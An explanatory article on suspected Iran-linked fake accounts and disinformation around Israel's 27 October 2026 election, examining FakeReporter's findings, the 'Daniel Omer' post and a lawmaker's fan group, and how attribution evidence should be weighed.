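# Suspected Iranian interference online in Israel's election of 27 October 2026

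## The election, the watchdog and how fake accounts are traced to a country

Israel held a general election on 27 October 2026, its first since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The next day FakeReporter, an Israeli non-governmental group that tracks fake accounts and false content, published a study of polling-day falsehoods that reported finding network infrastructure linked to Iran. Other fake accounts targeting the election had already raised suspicions of Iranian involvement during the campaign.

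Accounts of this kind usually belong to an influence operation, an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. A fake account is one with a false identity, whether a person or a program runs it. Its persona is the invented name, picture and history. A network is a set of accounts that researchers judge to have the same operator. Attribution is a judgement, made with varying confidence, about who that operator is. "Iran-linked" means that a named source has found a connection to Iran, but the term does not specify who ordered or paid for the activity.

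### The vote

The main question in the election was whether Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's longest-serving prime minister, would stay in office. His party, Likud, led a bloc of right-wing and religious parties. The largest party in the opposition bloc was Yashar, led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief of staff. Two Arab-led lists stood outside both blocs, and the campaign was partly a dispute over whether any government could depend on their seats.

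Three days before the vote, The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026) described the two blocs as nearly level in the polls. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026) reported that most television polls had put the opposition bloc ahead and Yashar first among the parties. In the count, the opposition bloc finished behind and Yashar did not come first.

| Bloc | Lists and seats | Total |
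|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's bloc | Likud 27, United Torah Judaism 7, Otzma Yehudit 7, Shas 6, Religious Zionism 6 | 53 |
| Opposition bloc | Yashar 21, Together 12, Democrats 8, Yisrael Beytenu 7 | 48 |
| Arab-led lists | Joint List 11, Ra'am 8 | 19 |

Turnout was 77.9%, with 5,690,778 valid ballots, according to Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026). That is about 47,000 valid votes for each of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. A party list needed 184,947 votes to win any seats.

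Neither bloc won the 61 seats needed for a majority. The opposition and the Arab-led lists together held 67, which China Daily's *Israel officially announces election results, confirming opposition majority* (2026) treated as a majority. That majority was doubtful because several opposition leaders had ruled out relying on Arab parties, as i24NEWS's *Israel completes vote count with Netanyahu's bloc short of a majority* (2026) pointed out. On 8 November, President Isaac Herzog gave Eisenkot the first chance to form a government, with 28 days to do so and a possible 14 more, according to Globes' *President tasks Gadi Eisenkot with forming new government* (2026). On 6 December, with the 28 days running out, there was still no government, and Israel National News' *Eisenkot weighs mandate extension as haredi talks remain unresolved* (2026) reported that Eisenkot was considering whether to ask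 for the extra time.

In a separate affair, Likud amplified allegations of a stolen election without sharing evidence, as ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026) noted. Meanwhile Justice Noam Sohlberg, chairman of the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, had directed the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, to investigate suspected foreign interference. The Jerusalem Post described suspected foreign funding, possibly from Qatar and Turkey, meant to affect turnout among Arab citizens. Qatar denied it. The committee's acting director general called that day's press reports unfounded and said the inquiry did not concern any particular sector. The inquiry was still open when Sohlberg handed over the official results on 4 November. *Herzog receives official election results* (Eichner, 2026) quoted him warning of "voices seeking to undermine the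 election results".

That inquiry and the Iranian cases are both called foreign interference, but the reported suspicion in the inquiry concerned funding, so it is not evidence for or against fake accounts being run from Iran.

### Two wars and a Hebrew-reading audience

Levaton, in *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media*, describes how two Israeli research institutes studied covert campaigns around Israel's 2022 election. Dozens of fake Twitter accounts posing as Israelis urged the far-right politician Itamar Ben Gvir to break up a joint list. Hundreds of coordinated accounts, some posting in Arabic, tried to lower turnout in the last days before the vote and on polling day. Afterwards, a smaller group spread claims of fraud and called for protests.

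Since then Israel and Iran have fought two wars, one lasting twelve days in June 2025 and another that began on 28 February 2026. Iranian missiles hit buildings in the city of Petah Tikva in both wars. People in range of missiles look for news constantly, and Hebrew-language accounts supplied it.

FakeReporter followed eight influence networks on X, Facebook, TikTok and Telegram between 13 and 18 June 2025, and Ynet's *Without firing a single shot* reports the findings. Some accounts tried to frighten Israelis. The channels Zchutenu and Azaka T'kifa ("Attack Alert") shared videos of missile strikes, many of them fake, and Kol David, an Iranian-backed Hebrew channel on X, made baseless claims that Iran had downed Israeli F-35 jets. Other content targeted the leadership. Zchutenu carried doctored videos of Netanyahu boarding a flight to safety, and "Sara Aviram", a profile with more than 20,000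 followers, spread deepfakes and edited clips on the same theme. A TikTok channel called News Israel, with about 1,400 followers, attacked the prime minister's handling of the war. Other posts set Israelis against each other by accusing supporters of particular parties of being Iranian agents.

After the ceasefire, most of the networks "returned to routine", meaning they posted against Netanyahu and the government, while the Iranian-affiliated profiles kept claiming victory. Ynet's headline attributes the whole effort to Iran, but the report itself separated Iranian-affiliated profiles from the other foreign ones, so calling them "eight Iranian networks" would overstate Iran's role.

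Many of these channels drew only hundreds or thousands of views. Views are the number of times a platform says it displayed a post, so they don't measure how many people saw it or changed their minds. When Ynet asked FakeReporter about the low numbers, the group said that operators build such accounts slowly and keep them dormant until the right moment, and that winning over one journalist or minor activist can achieve more than reaching a large audience. It also said that some operators use the accounts to recruit agents, a few of them unwitting. The group's argument is plausible but hard to test, because it never treats a small audience as evidence that a network is unimportant.

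A broader study by the Israel Internet Association examined 592 fact-checks from 23 countries covering the same twelve days. The Jerusalem Post reported that about a fifth of the false items were AI-generated, and 90% of those stood to benefit Iran's side. More than 70% of all the false content was real footage attributed to the wrong time, place or setting. The study did not establish who made the items.

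The 2026 war showed how such material spreads. *Israel*, an analysis by FakeReporter published by IWPR (the Institute for War and Peace Reporting), starts with Telegram, a messaging app that 65% of Israelis use and where anyone can run a public channel anonymously. In the first 72 hours of the war, popular channels gained tens of thousands of subscribers, and some passed half a million, an audience comparable to those of the main television newscasts. FakeReporter's explanation is that military censorship slows the official media, so people under bombardment who want news sooner turn to channels with no duty to verify anything. Users then forward items into private groups without the original source, so the items seem to come from a cousin or a neighbour.

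The group identified at least five foreign networks pushing pro-Iranian messages in Hebrew during that war. One channel, Iran Hayom, borrowed its branding from Israel's most widely distributed newspaper. On X, more than 130 bot accounts (accounts run by programs) produced a third of the pro-regime content, and 43% of them were created in February 2026, the month the war began. The analysis doesn't include a total for that content, so the share gives little indication of how much the bots posted.

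FakeReporter says pro-government figures with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted material from Iran Hayom and a second operation, Isnad, because it made the government's critics look bad. The group says it told some of these people where the material came from, and that they did not much care. This supports its argument that a network can matter without a large following of its own, but FakeReporter is the only source for the account.

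### Who FakeReporter is

Much of the evidence about Iranian accounts in Israel comes from FakeReporter, which its chief executive, Achiya Schatz, started with a few other activists in 2020. The New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter* traces the idea to that year's protests against Netanyahu, where a far-right mob attacked Schatz during a live stream. The police asked for hard drives, though anyone could watch the footage online. The New Israel Fund, a charity that supports liberal causes in Israel, already financed the three groups that began FakeReporter as a joint venture. It then provided seed money for FakeReporter to become a separate charity. The Sigrid Rausing Trust's *FakeReporter* profile lists a second grant, which the Fund distributes.

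Anyone can report a suspicious post or account to FakeReporter, whose staff and volunteers sort the reports, investigate and publish. The group says it combines professional intelligence experts with a crowdsourced research platform. By 2023 it had 15 full-time staff and more than 3,000 volunteers. It passes findings to journalists, security forces, legislators and the platforms, and presses the platforms to remove accounts or posts. In an appeal from about a year after FakeReporter was founded, the New Israel Fund credited it with exposing Iranian attempts to interfere in Israeli politics online.

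The watchdog's politics give supporters of Netanyahu reason to read its work warily. Schatz was once communications director of Breaking the Silence, which publishes soldiers' testimony critical of the army's conduct in the occupied territories. Ori Kol, a co-founder of the watchdog, also founded Mehazkim, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media* describes as Israel's largest "liberal-leaning" media project. Before the Gaza war, the watchdog mainly helped people who faced online harassment for speaking out against corruption, according to Michigan Public's *Is it true or not?* (2023). Its analysis of the 2026 war devotes nearly as much space to Israeli politicians and broadcasters as to Iran.

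After reports of a covert Israeli campaign aimed at American lawmakers, Schatz told the programme carried by Michigan Public (2024), "I don't trust these kinds of tools in the hands of anyone." The June 2025 report is better evidence of the group's fairness than any such statement. It exposed foreign accounts that were attacking Netanyahu, and a group working only for the opposition would have had a reason to leave them alone.

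A more practical worry is that few others can check the work. The Israel Internet Association found that only two Israeli fact-checking groups, FakeReporter and Bodkim, were active during the June 2025 war. Together they published 58 checks, none in Arabic. FakeReporter supports Bodkim financially.

### From a suspicious account to a country

Showing that an account is fake is much easier than showing who runs it, and evidence about the operator varies widely in strength.

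Muddled Hebrew genders and stiff, translated sentences used to be the first clue that a supposed Israeli might not be one. David Siman-Tov, an Israeli researcher of influence operations, told Levaton that generative tools have largely removed such errors. These errors only ever suggested that the writer was not a native Hebrew speaker, which is true of a great many Israelis. Posting hours can expose an operator many time zones away, but they are little help here because Tehran is only half an hour ahead of Israel in summer and ninety minutes ahead in winter.

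Researchers can learn more from reused pictures and text. If twenty accounts post the same paragraph within a minute, someone is probably coordinating them, and a profile photo taken from a stranger shows that the persona is false, but neither identifies the country responsible. People also copy each other, and the pro-government figures who reposted Iran Hayom would look like part of its network if researchers compared only the texts. Subject matter is even weaker evidence of where an account is run from. Six days before the vote, Eisenkot's own account posted a video in which an AI-generated Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, promised Netanyahu a bomb as a present.

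Technical infrastructure is harder to explain away. It includes the servers, web domains, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) that a network depends on. In the American case, Michigan Public reported that several of the campaign's websites shared one IP address, "suggesting common ownership". A shared address doesn't prove common ownership, because cheap hosting firms put many unrelated customers on a single address, but several shared elements together make coincidence unlikely. Working out the location takes a further inference, because an operator in Iran can rent a server in Germany, and anyone can route traffic so that it seems to leave from Tehran. A report of "infrastructure linked to Iran" is therefore more useful if it specifies which element is linked, and whether the link is to the country or to an earlier Iranian operation.

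Overlap with a known network is often stronger evidence. An account that shares a phone number or an administrator with an operation already traced to Iran probably has the same operator. This inference depends on the earlier attribution being correct, however, and accounts change hands. Levaton describes a network of Facebook groups that used AI-generated images to attract religious and conservative Israelis, then moved them to WhatsApp groups that collected their personal data. One of the Facebook groups was a copy of a popular cooking forum called "Mothers Cook Together". Private investigators connected the accounts to foreign phone numbers and to earlier operations, some apparently from Eastern Europe. This was enough to call the network foreign, but researchers could not determine whether it came from China, Russia or Iran. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the groups after the newspaper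 Haaretz exposed them, but a takedown does not establish which country ran a network.

Platforms and intelligence agencies are best placed to trace fake accounts. A platform holds login records, device details and payment records, and an agency may have intercepted messages or a human source. Confirmation from either is the strongest evidence an outsider is likely to get, but the outsider usually has to take it on trust. In Israel, that trust is a partisan matter. Eichner reported that an opposition lawmaker called the head of the Shin Bet "political" at the meeting that approved the election results. Even a sound confirmation may identify the operator without establishing whether a state agency, a contractor or a volunteer was giving the orders.

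A hypothetical fake account, "Tamar", poses as a nurse from Haifa. A language model writes its posts in faultless Hebrew, and they appear during waking hours in Israel. Its picture came from an image generator and appears nowhere else online, and no other account uses its wording. On the weak tests, Tamar looks like an ordinary Israeli. But the platform's own records show that the logins come through a server also used to manage a known Iranian channel, and that the account's recovery number was used to register forty other profiles in one afternoon. A real nurse in Haifa with no connection to Iran could look far more suspicious than Tamar on the weak tests if she had recently arrived from abroad, wrote clumsy Hebrew, posted after night shifts, used a stock photo and pasted in party slogans.

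## FakeReporter's election-day study and its Iranian finding

Most of what is publicly known about the study comes from a Hebrew article on the news site Ynet, *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that never were, ballot slips nobody spoiled") (Kahan, 2026). Kahan reports that false posts on polling day drew more than 3 million views in total, and that politicians, online influencers and media channels spread them. He says the aims were to sway public opinion, intimidate voters and undermine trust in the true results.

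Much of the content presented voting by Arab citizens as a threat or claimed that someone was tampering with the ballot. The biggest item was an AI-generated image of crowds at a polling station in the Arab town of Sakhnin. Netanyahu shared it from Channel 14, a right-wing broadcaster, along with the channel's claim that someone had spoiled the ballot slips of right-wing parties. The other items Kahan describes in detail are rumours from an anonymous Telegram channel and a partisan X account. He connects none of this material to Iran.

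### How much ground the study covers

The study covers a single day, and the posts described in detail by Kahan appeared on X and Telegram. He does not say whether FakeReporter searched Facebook, Instagram and TikTok as thoroughly, or how it chose which posts to include. If the group worked from public reports, as it normally does, the study includes only falsehoods that somebody noticed, and the 3 million figure is the sum of their view counts rather than an estimate of all the false content Israelis saw that day.

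The study was done quickly, though Kahan calls it comprehensive. Ynet published his article at 18:40 Israeli time on 28 October, less than nineteen hours after polling day ended. That is enough time to find the most prominent posts, check them and add up their view counts, but it is a short time to trace an unfamiliar set of accounts to a foreign country.

A collection of prominent posts is also likely to miss campaigns designed to stay small. Achiya Schatz, the head of FakeReporter, discussed these in an interview for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the Israeli watchdog tracking conspiracy theories, AI bots and online manipulation* (2026). According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that AI increasingly powers "micro-campaigns" aimed at specific audiences, and that these campaigns are easy to scale up because nobody has to write each message. A thousand differently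 worded messages with 300 views each would total 300,000 views without any one post standing out.

### What FakeReporter found about Iran

Kahan refers to "suspicion of Iranian interference" under the headline and to "network infrastructure linked to Iran" in his first paragraph. He asserts the infrastructure's link to Iran but presents interference only as a suspicion. Interference is a larger claim because it means that somebody used the infrastructure to affect the election.

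The Hebrew is also less technical than the English translation. *Tashtit*, the word for infrastructure, often means an organised cell in Israeli security reporting, and *reshet* can mean either a network or the internet. Kahan's phrase could refer to servers and web domains, or to a group of accounts working together. FakeReporter presumably has some technical evidence if the phrase means servers, but if it means accounts, the link could rest on anything from a shared phone number to similar slogans.

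In his summary, Kahan does not name an account, channel or website in this infrastructure, and no other outlet appears to have identified one. Its size, platform and content are also unclear, as is whether it favoured or opposed Netanyahu. His list of those who spread the false posts includes no foreign accounts. The Iran-linked part may have contributed too little to mention, it may have been separate from the posts that FakeReporter counted, or the list may be incomplete.

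FakeReporter has been more specific before. Its June 2025 report gave the number of networks, the platforms they used and the dates of the monitoring. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported the group's view that an account that had shared an image attacking Netanyahu "appeared to be linked to an Iranian influence operation". The wording is cautious, but outsiders have something to check because it concerns a particular account and links it to an operation, not just a country.

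The election-day finding is weak as public evidence because it is one organisation's attribution, reported by one news site without the details needed to test it. This doesn't make it improbable. FakeReporter has followed Iranian activity in Hebrew for years and might well recognise a domain or phone number from an earlier case. Because the study appeared so quickly, such a match seems the most likely basis for the finding, and it could be good evidence. But this is a guess about the group's method, and it is no reason to assume that any particular earlier network was active on polling day.

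The group's expectations are also some reason for caution about its findings. The year before the election, it warned every member of the Knesset about foreign influence networks, according to Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. Researchers who expect a foreign network on polling day are better prepared to spot one, but also more likely to see one in ambiguous signs.

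In a post on X that same day, which Kahan reproduces, FakeReporter warned that government supporters were calling turnout in Arab towns "illogical" and treating it as a sign of fraud, bribery or foreign interference. The group called these claims unfounded. Its own claim of a foreign connection is more modest and comes from people with relevant experience, but it also needs evidence.

Two weeks before the vote, Blizovsky (2026), in *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not just deepfakes"), urged similar restraint about networks that seemed to serve Israeli parties. He argued that signs of coordination do not prove who ordered or paid for a network, and that there is no basis for blaming Likud for videos that discourage voting merely because low turnout might help it. Likewise, false stories about a rigged Israeli election may suit Iran, but that does not prove Iran was behind them, because Israelis had their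 own reasons to spread them.

The finding is easy to confuse with reports about a different set of accounts. Radio Farda's *هاآرتص* relays a report by the newspaper Haaretz about a network of fake "Iranian" accounts that encouraged Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day. Iran's state broadcaster covered what appears to be the same story in Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026), which puts the number of accounts in the hundreds. These accounts posed as Iranian, but that doesn't show where their operators were. Neither outlet's summary connects them to FakeReporter's finding, so they can't be used to supply the names missing from it.

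### The likeness of Shiri Bibas

Kahan also lists "use of the likeness of the late Shiri Bibas" among the study's findings. Gunmen kidnapped Bibas and her two small sons from their kibbutz on 7 October 2023, and she was killed in Gaza. The family became one of the best-known symbols of the attack.

Kahan applies the term AI only to the images that Netanyahu shared, and he lists the infrastructure linked to Iran as a separate finding. The text under the headline also puts the suspicion about Iran and the use of Shiri Bibas's likeness in different sentences. Because this item falls between the AI-generated images and the infrastructure in Kahan's list, a quick reader could mistakenly think Kahan says that Iran circulated an AI-generated likeness of Bibas.

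The Hebrew word he uses, *dmut*, can mean a figure, a character or a likeness. It could describe an AI-generated video, an edited photograph, a genuine picture with a false caption or a fake account using her face. The Israel Internet Association's study of the June 2025 war found far more real material in a false context than AI-generated material, so AI should not be the default assumption. Inspecting the item closely might not settle the matter either. Blizovsky points out that strange fingers, badly synchronised lips and a metallic voice are not a scientific test for AI, because ordinary editing, compression and poor recording can produce similar flaws.

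It therefore remains unclear whether the Bibas item was AI-generated and who first posted it, and there is no published basis for attributing it to Iran.

### How the 3 million views divide up

Kahan writes that the Sakhnin image alone drew more than 2 million views, which leaves roughly 1 million of the total for everything else in the study, including any Iran-linked posts.

The remainder of 1 million views is approximate because "more than 3 million" and "more than 2 million" are both minimum figures. The remainder would be only 200,000 if the true figures were 3.1 million and 2.9 million, and 1.8 million if they were 3.9 million and 2.1 million. The estimate of 1 million assumes that both figures exceed their round numbers by about the same amount.

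Netanyahu's other post, about the ballot slips, accounts for more of the remainder. Kahan says only that it got "hundreds of thousands" of views. The table shows how many million views would be left under several possible sets of figures.

| Assumption | Total | Sakhnin image | Ballot slips | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures, ballot-slip post at the low end | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
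| Round figures, ballot-slip post at the high end | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total well above 3 million | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Sakhnin image well above 2 million | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Based on the round figures, the two posts that Netanyahu shared account for at least 73% of all the views. The last column includes the Telegram and X rumours and the Bibas item as well as anything linked to Iran. If each of the Telegram channel's 123,000 followers saw a single post once, those views would make up a noticeable share of that column. The Iran-linked portion was probably well below 1 million views. It may have been zero, since a server has no views and FakeReporter may not have included any posts from the infrastructure in its total. Under any of these assumptions, a headline attributing 3 million views to suspected Iranian interference would be wrong.

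The total probably understates how often the false stories appeared on people's screens. FakeReporter could count only posts it had found, and those posts kept gaining views after it published. A screenshot of a post uploaded elsewhere has a separate view count. Text messages and private WhatsApp groups have no public count, and Schatz said in the Reuters Institute interview that his team had exposed influence operations on both. These gaps could lower the count more for a covert network than for a prime minister's public post, but there is no way to tell by how much.

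The 3 million views could still have come from far fewer people. Someone who sees the same post on a phone and later on a laptop can add two views, and someone who sees several posts adds a view for each. If each person saw five of the posts once, 3 million views would represent 600,000 people. Some of them may have been outside Israel, and some may have opened a post only to ridicule it.

View counts are even weaker evidence of how people voted. Blizovsky separates four claims that reports about AI in elections often conflate: that a technology exists, that somebody used it, that somebody distributed the result in a coordinated way, and that it changed how people voted. He writes that most published cases do not show the last of these. His example is a fake phone call from 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told thousands of New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The call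 was plainly an attempt to keep people from voting, but the number of calls does not show how many people stayed home because of it.

A seat in Israel's election corresponded to about 47,000 valid votes. Even if Iran-linked posts had received all of the remaining 1 million views, they would have had to change one vote for every 21 views to move a full seat's worth of votes, which is hard to believe of posts that people mostly scroll past. Far fewer votes could matter to a party close to gaining or losing a seat, so the calculation doesn't rule out an effect on the result. It also leaves out trust in the count, which a false story can damage without changing anyone's vote.

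## Two Iran-linked fakes before the vote: the "Daniel Omer" account and a lawmaker's fan group

FakeReporter did not identify any accounts in its published polling-day finding, but it was more specific in two earlier cases. In late 2025, the watchdog reported that an Iranian operator was running a Facebook fan group for an opposition lawmaker. In the summer of 2026, it linked an X account called "Daniel Omer" to an Iranian influence operation.

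### The Ceausescu post

The "Daniel Omer" account posted an image of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his wife, Sara, surrounded by menacing soldiers, with the caption "Their end will be the same as the Ceausescus... It's them or us." A firing squad shot Nicolae Ceausescu, Romania's communist dictator, and his wife, Elena, after a hasty trial in December 1989.

Ifrah (2026) described the post on 11 August in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*, but did not say when it appeared. It seems to have been online by 19 July, because Suren Karapetov, a tour guide and political blogger, attacked it that evening in a column for Channel 9, a Russian-language Israeli broadcaster. Karapetov's *Это уже не про политику* (2026) ("This is no longer about politics") differs from Ifrah's account in small details. He calls the post's author "Dani Omer", mentions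 more than one picture and gives the caption as "The fate of the Ceausescu family awaits you". Channel 9 credits its picture to Facebook rather than X.

Both writers are almost certainly describing the same persona, though perhaps not the same post. Dani is the usual short form of Daniel, and translation could explain the different wording. The credit may mean that someone had copied the post to Facebook, or that the persona also had a profile there.

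Karapetov wrote that the pictures were edited with AI, but that was his impression, not the result of a test, and Ifrah did not say how the image was made. The scene never happened, so somebody fabricated it. A generative model is now the easiest tool for that, but ordinary photo editing could have produced something similar. The deception only required people to believe that an angry Israeli had posted the picture, not that soldiers had really seized the Netanyahus, so how the image was made matters less here than it does for the AI-generated crowd in Sakhnin.

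FakeReporter has not made public its reasons for doubting that. Its statement that the account "appeared to be linked" to an Iranian operation suggests that it matched the account to a network it already knew, as it has done before. Ynet's *Iranian social media bots resurface, sowing discord in Israeli society* describes about 60 profiles, most of them on Facebook, that had produced more than 18,000 posts. Some disappeared for months and then came back with new names and stolen personal details. One profile, "Daniel Oz", returned with the first name David. Researchers must have compared something other than names to recognise the same operator, and they may have done the same with "Daniel Omer". The first name Oz and Omer share is not evidence of a link, since Daniel is a very common name in Israel.

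The watchdog also told Ifrah that Iranian networks are behind most of the campaigns in Israel. If that is right, Iran is a sensible first guess for any foreign account posing as an Israeli, but it can't show who ran this account.

Ifrah's article includes no response from X or Likud and does not report whether X suspended the account.

### Why Netanyahu's supporters spread it

According to Ifrah, Netanyahu's supporters shared the post widely as evidence of an incitement campaign against him. That accusation is especially serious in Israel, where a right-wing extremist murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 after protesters had displayed pictures of Rabin in Nazi uniform.

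For this sort of post, the operator needs only one persona who seems to belong to the opposition and one message vile enough to alarm the government's supporters. Those supporters take the post as proof of what their opponents really think and share it with a warning. Their friends become angry at real opposition voters, who resent being blamed for something they never wrote. The people who share the post reject its message, but they have to believe that its author is real. Their followers become the fake account's audience, as happened with the pro-government figures who reposted Iran Hayom.

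Karapetov, for example, took Omer for a real opponent of the government in his column. He treated dozens of enthusiastic comments under the post as further evidence and wrote that they explained why the Netanyahu family had asked for stronger protection from the Shin Bet. He worried that a zealot might imitate Vera Zasulich, the Russian revolutionary who shot the governor of St Petersburg in 1878, and he called for harsh measures against such "oppositionists". He added that a reader's own politics no longer mattered. Most of this would have been a reasonable response to a threat from a real Israeli, which is why readers find it hard to avoid helping an operator in this way.

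The comments are harder to interpret. Some may have come from other fake accounts, since FakeReporter has found bot networks that work as a "choir" to create an illusion of mass support. Others were probably genuine. Roy Shushan of FakeReporter told Ifrah that interference networks "bring out reactions that might not otherwise have been expressed" and then amplify them. On that view, a real person who applauds an execution fantasy has been manipulated into expressing genuine approval.

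Some Israelis compared Netanyahu to Ceausescu in earnest. On 30 July, eleven days after Karapetov's column, the i24NEWS presenter Sharon Gal repeatedly asked the veteran journalist Dan Shilon on air why he had shared a post making the comparison. Yak's *Дан Шилон обрушился на Шарона Галя* (2026) ("Dan Shilon lashes out at Sharon Gal") reports that Shilon defended it, denied hating Netanyahu and called Gal an idiot. Yak does not identify the post, so it is unclear whether it was Omer's.

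There was also genuine incitement. The Jerusalem Post's *Court charges man for X posts calling to kill Benjamin Netanyahu* describes an indictment listing 21 posts that a man from Ein Hahoresh published ahead of the election, including calls to behead a Likud lawmaker. Exposing "Daniel Omer" removes one example that Netanyahu's supporters had used, but it doesn't refute the complaint that he faced incitement. It also shows that real threats make a false one easier to believe.

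Real people spread a foreign network's posts out of agreement as well as outrage. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes "Rebecca Elia", a supposed 34-year-old soccer fan from Tel Aviv who detested Netanyahu and whose posts received hundreds of likes and shares. Feuer, who attributes the persona to a foreign influence network, had 45 Facebook friends in common with it, including journalists, activists and academics. Elia's readers were mostly enthusiastic, so the persona mainly needed people who agreed with it, while the Omer account was useful to an operator even when it appalled people.

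Organisations can make the same mistake. *Iranian Influence Operation Targeting Israeli Arabs Exposed* (2025), a brief by the American think tank FDD, covers a suspected Iranian operation in Arabic that the watchdog FakeReporter uncovered in December 2025. The operation's fake organisations and accounts persuaded real politicians, media outlets and civil society groups to repeat its messages without knowing where they came from. By FakeReporter's count, nearly a fifth of the disinformation campaigns it has identified got at least one item into the Israeli media as genuine news.

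Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, described this kind of repetition in *ההתמודדות הלאומית עם השפעה זרה במרחב הדיגיטלי* (2026) ("National handling of foreign influence in the digital sphere"). According to the report, people who don't know that a message comes from a foreign source may repeat it and so bring it into domestic debate.

### Naama Lazimi's fan group

In the second case, Naama Lazimi, a Knesset member from the opposition Democrats party, became suspicious of a Facebook group that operated in her name and had thousands of Israeli members. She asked FakeReporter about it. Ynetnews reported that investigators found that an Iranian operator, posing as an Israeli, had created the group and was running it. The operator regularly posted inflammatory content, and many members did not know they were taking part in a foreign operation.

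The investigators have not made public how they identified the operator. They may have started from the administrator's profile, but neither Ynetnews nor All Israel News' *Watchdog warns foreign-run social media accounts seek to influence Israeli election* mentions a phone number, a login location or an overlap with an earlier network. Both articles draw on the same warning from FakeReporter, so neither independently confirms the other.

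The order of events is clearer than the dates. Lazimi went to FakeReporter, and investigators reached their conclusion. She then asked Meta more than once to remove the group. She also alerted the National Cyber Directorate, the government body responsible for civilian cyber defence. When Ynetnews published its article, the directorate had taken no effective steps and the group was still active.

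Ynetnews gives no dates for Lazimi's appeals but places them before a letter that FakeReporter sent to all members of the Knesset in 2025. The letter probably went out in the last three months of that year, because All Israel News refers to a Microsoft report published that October. That means Meta knew of the complaint at least about ten months before the election. The articles do not establish how long the group had existed by then, or whether it survived until polling day.

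Neither article includes a reply from Meta, so its reason for not acting is unclear. Meta may have examined the group and rejected the attribution, or nobody there may have properly reviewed the complaint. It may also have been reluctant to shut down a forum that thousands of real Israelis used, although it could in principle have removed only the operator.

Facebook and Twitter did act in an earlier case, which The Jerusalem Post described, citing the BBC. An Iranian disinformation unit had allegedly created a fake ultra-Orthodox news group during the May 2021 war between Israel and Hamas. After FakeReporter notified the two platforms, they deactivated all of the group's pages and profiles, though its Telegram channel stayed up. Because the network was a fake news outlet, the platforms could remove it without closing a community of a real politician's supporters.

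Meta can also trace operators who try to hide. In August 2026 it disrupted a different Iran-linked campaign whose operators had routed all their traffic through proxy and hosting services in the United States and Canada, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). A similar check on the administrator of Lazimi's fan group could have supported or undermined FakeReporter's conclusion.

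### "Sleeper cells" and generative AI

In its letter, FakeReporter warned about what it called "sleeper cells" and gave the fan group as an example. FakeReporter uses the term for pages and profiles that look like normal support accounts for a politician or party and gain followers and trust over a long period. Then, on a "day-of-action" signal, they abruptly change tone and spread disinformation at a critical moment in the campaign.

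Lazimi's group fits the first half of this description. It looked like a supporters' page and had built up a large membership. But it was already posting inflammatory material rather than lying dormant, and neither article describes a signal or a sudden change of tone. No one has connected the group to the Iran-linked infrastructure that FakeReporter reported on polling day.

This makes the idea difficult to test. Until the signal comes, a sleeper cell looks like any other support group, so a lack of suspicious behaviour can't count against the theory. The best evidence would be a posting history showing that a group behaved normally for months and then began giving false voting instructions just before an election. FakeReporter had good reason to warn politicians before such evidence appeared, because by then the damage would be done. It asked them to review their digital accounts thoroughly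 and check anything suspicious. Lazimi's case suggests this advice is useful, since she noticed the problem herself.

The letter contrasted these groups with the "primitive bots" of earlier elections and attributed much of the change to generative AI. According to Ynetnews, models can create realistic profile photos of people who do not exist, write responses that fit the context, and hold political debates.

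As with "Tamar", an image search can't find the original of a generated face because there isn't one. Replies used to be a weakness of fake accounts too, because a simple bot that posts prepared slogans soon gives itself away when asked a question. A language model can answer the question and keep up an argument over several messages. For an operator running a group with thousands of members, this could replace hours of work by someone who knows Israeli politics well.

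Clumsy sentences were already a poor clue to a fake account, because fakes could be written in fluent Hebrew. Ifrah reports that such Hebrew can now be produced within seconds and at minimal cost. Someone still has to know which arguments will anger which Israelis.

None of this shows that AI helped to run the fan group. Ynetnews and All Israel News discuss these abilities as part of the wider threat, and neither connects a specific picture or reply in the group to a model. The one deepfake Ynetnews illustrates is a scam that uses a fake interview with the governor of the Bank of Israel to promote a bogus financial product. Ynetnews does not attribute it to Iran.

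Even clear signs of AI would reveal little about who was responsible. Meta told Axios that it finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, so its presence would not distinguish an Iranian network from a Russian one, or from ordinary Israelis, who use the same tools.

### How the two cases compare

FakeReporter describes both as attempts to deepen political hostility. The fan group addressed Israelis who already liked Lazimi and tried to make them angrier. "Daniel Omer" posed as someone from roughly the same side of politics, but much of the anger came from the other side. If Iranian operators ran both, they were posing as opponents of Netanyahu to anger his supporters as well as his critics.

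The two audiences are hard to compare by size. Thousands of people joined the fan group, but it is unclear how many of them read the posts, and Ifrah gives no view count for the Omer image. The image may have reached many more people, but most would have seen it once, with a hostile comment attached. Members of the fan group could see the operator's posts for months, among people they agreed with. That gave the operator more chances to influence them, and also a list of Lazimi's supporters, though there is no report that anyone used it.

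The attribution of the fan group is somewhat stronger. FakeReporter looked into the group at the request of the person the group imitated, and reportedly reached a definite conclusion about who created and ran it. For "Daniel Omer", the watchdog claimed only an apparent link to an operation. But in both cases the public has only FakeReporter's word, not published evidence.

Both findings were convenient for Netanyahu's opponents. One let them disown a call for his execution, and the other let Lazimi disown an inflammatory group that used her name. That is a reason to ask for the watchdog's evidence, but it does not make the findings false. Lazimi's repeated appeals to Meta slightly support the findings, because Meta was the organisation best able to discover if the administrator was actually an ordinary Israeli.

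## The foreign networks that researchers mapped between July and October 2026
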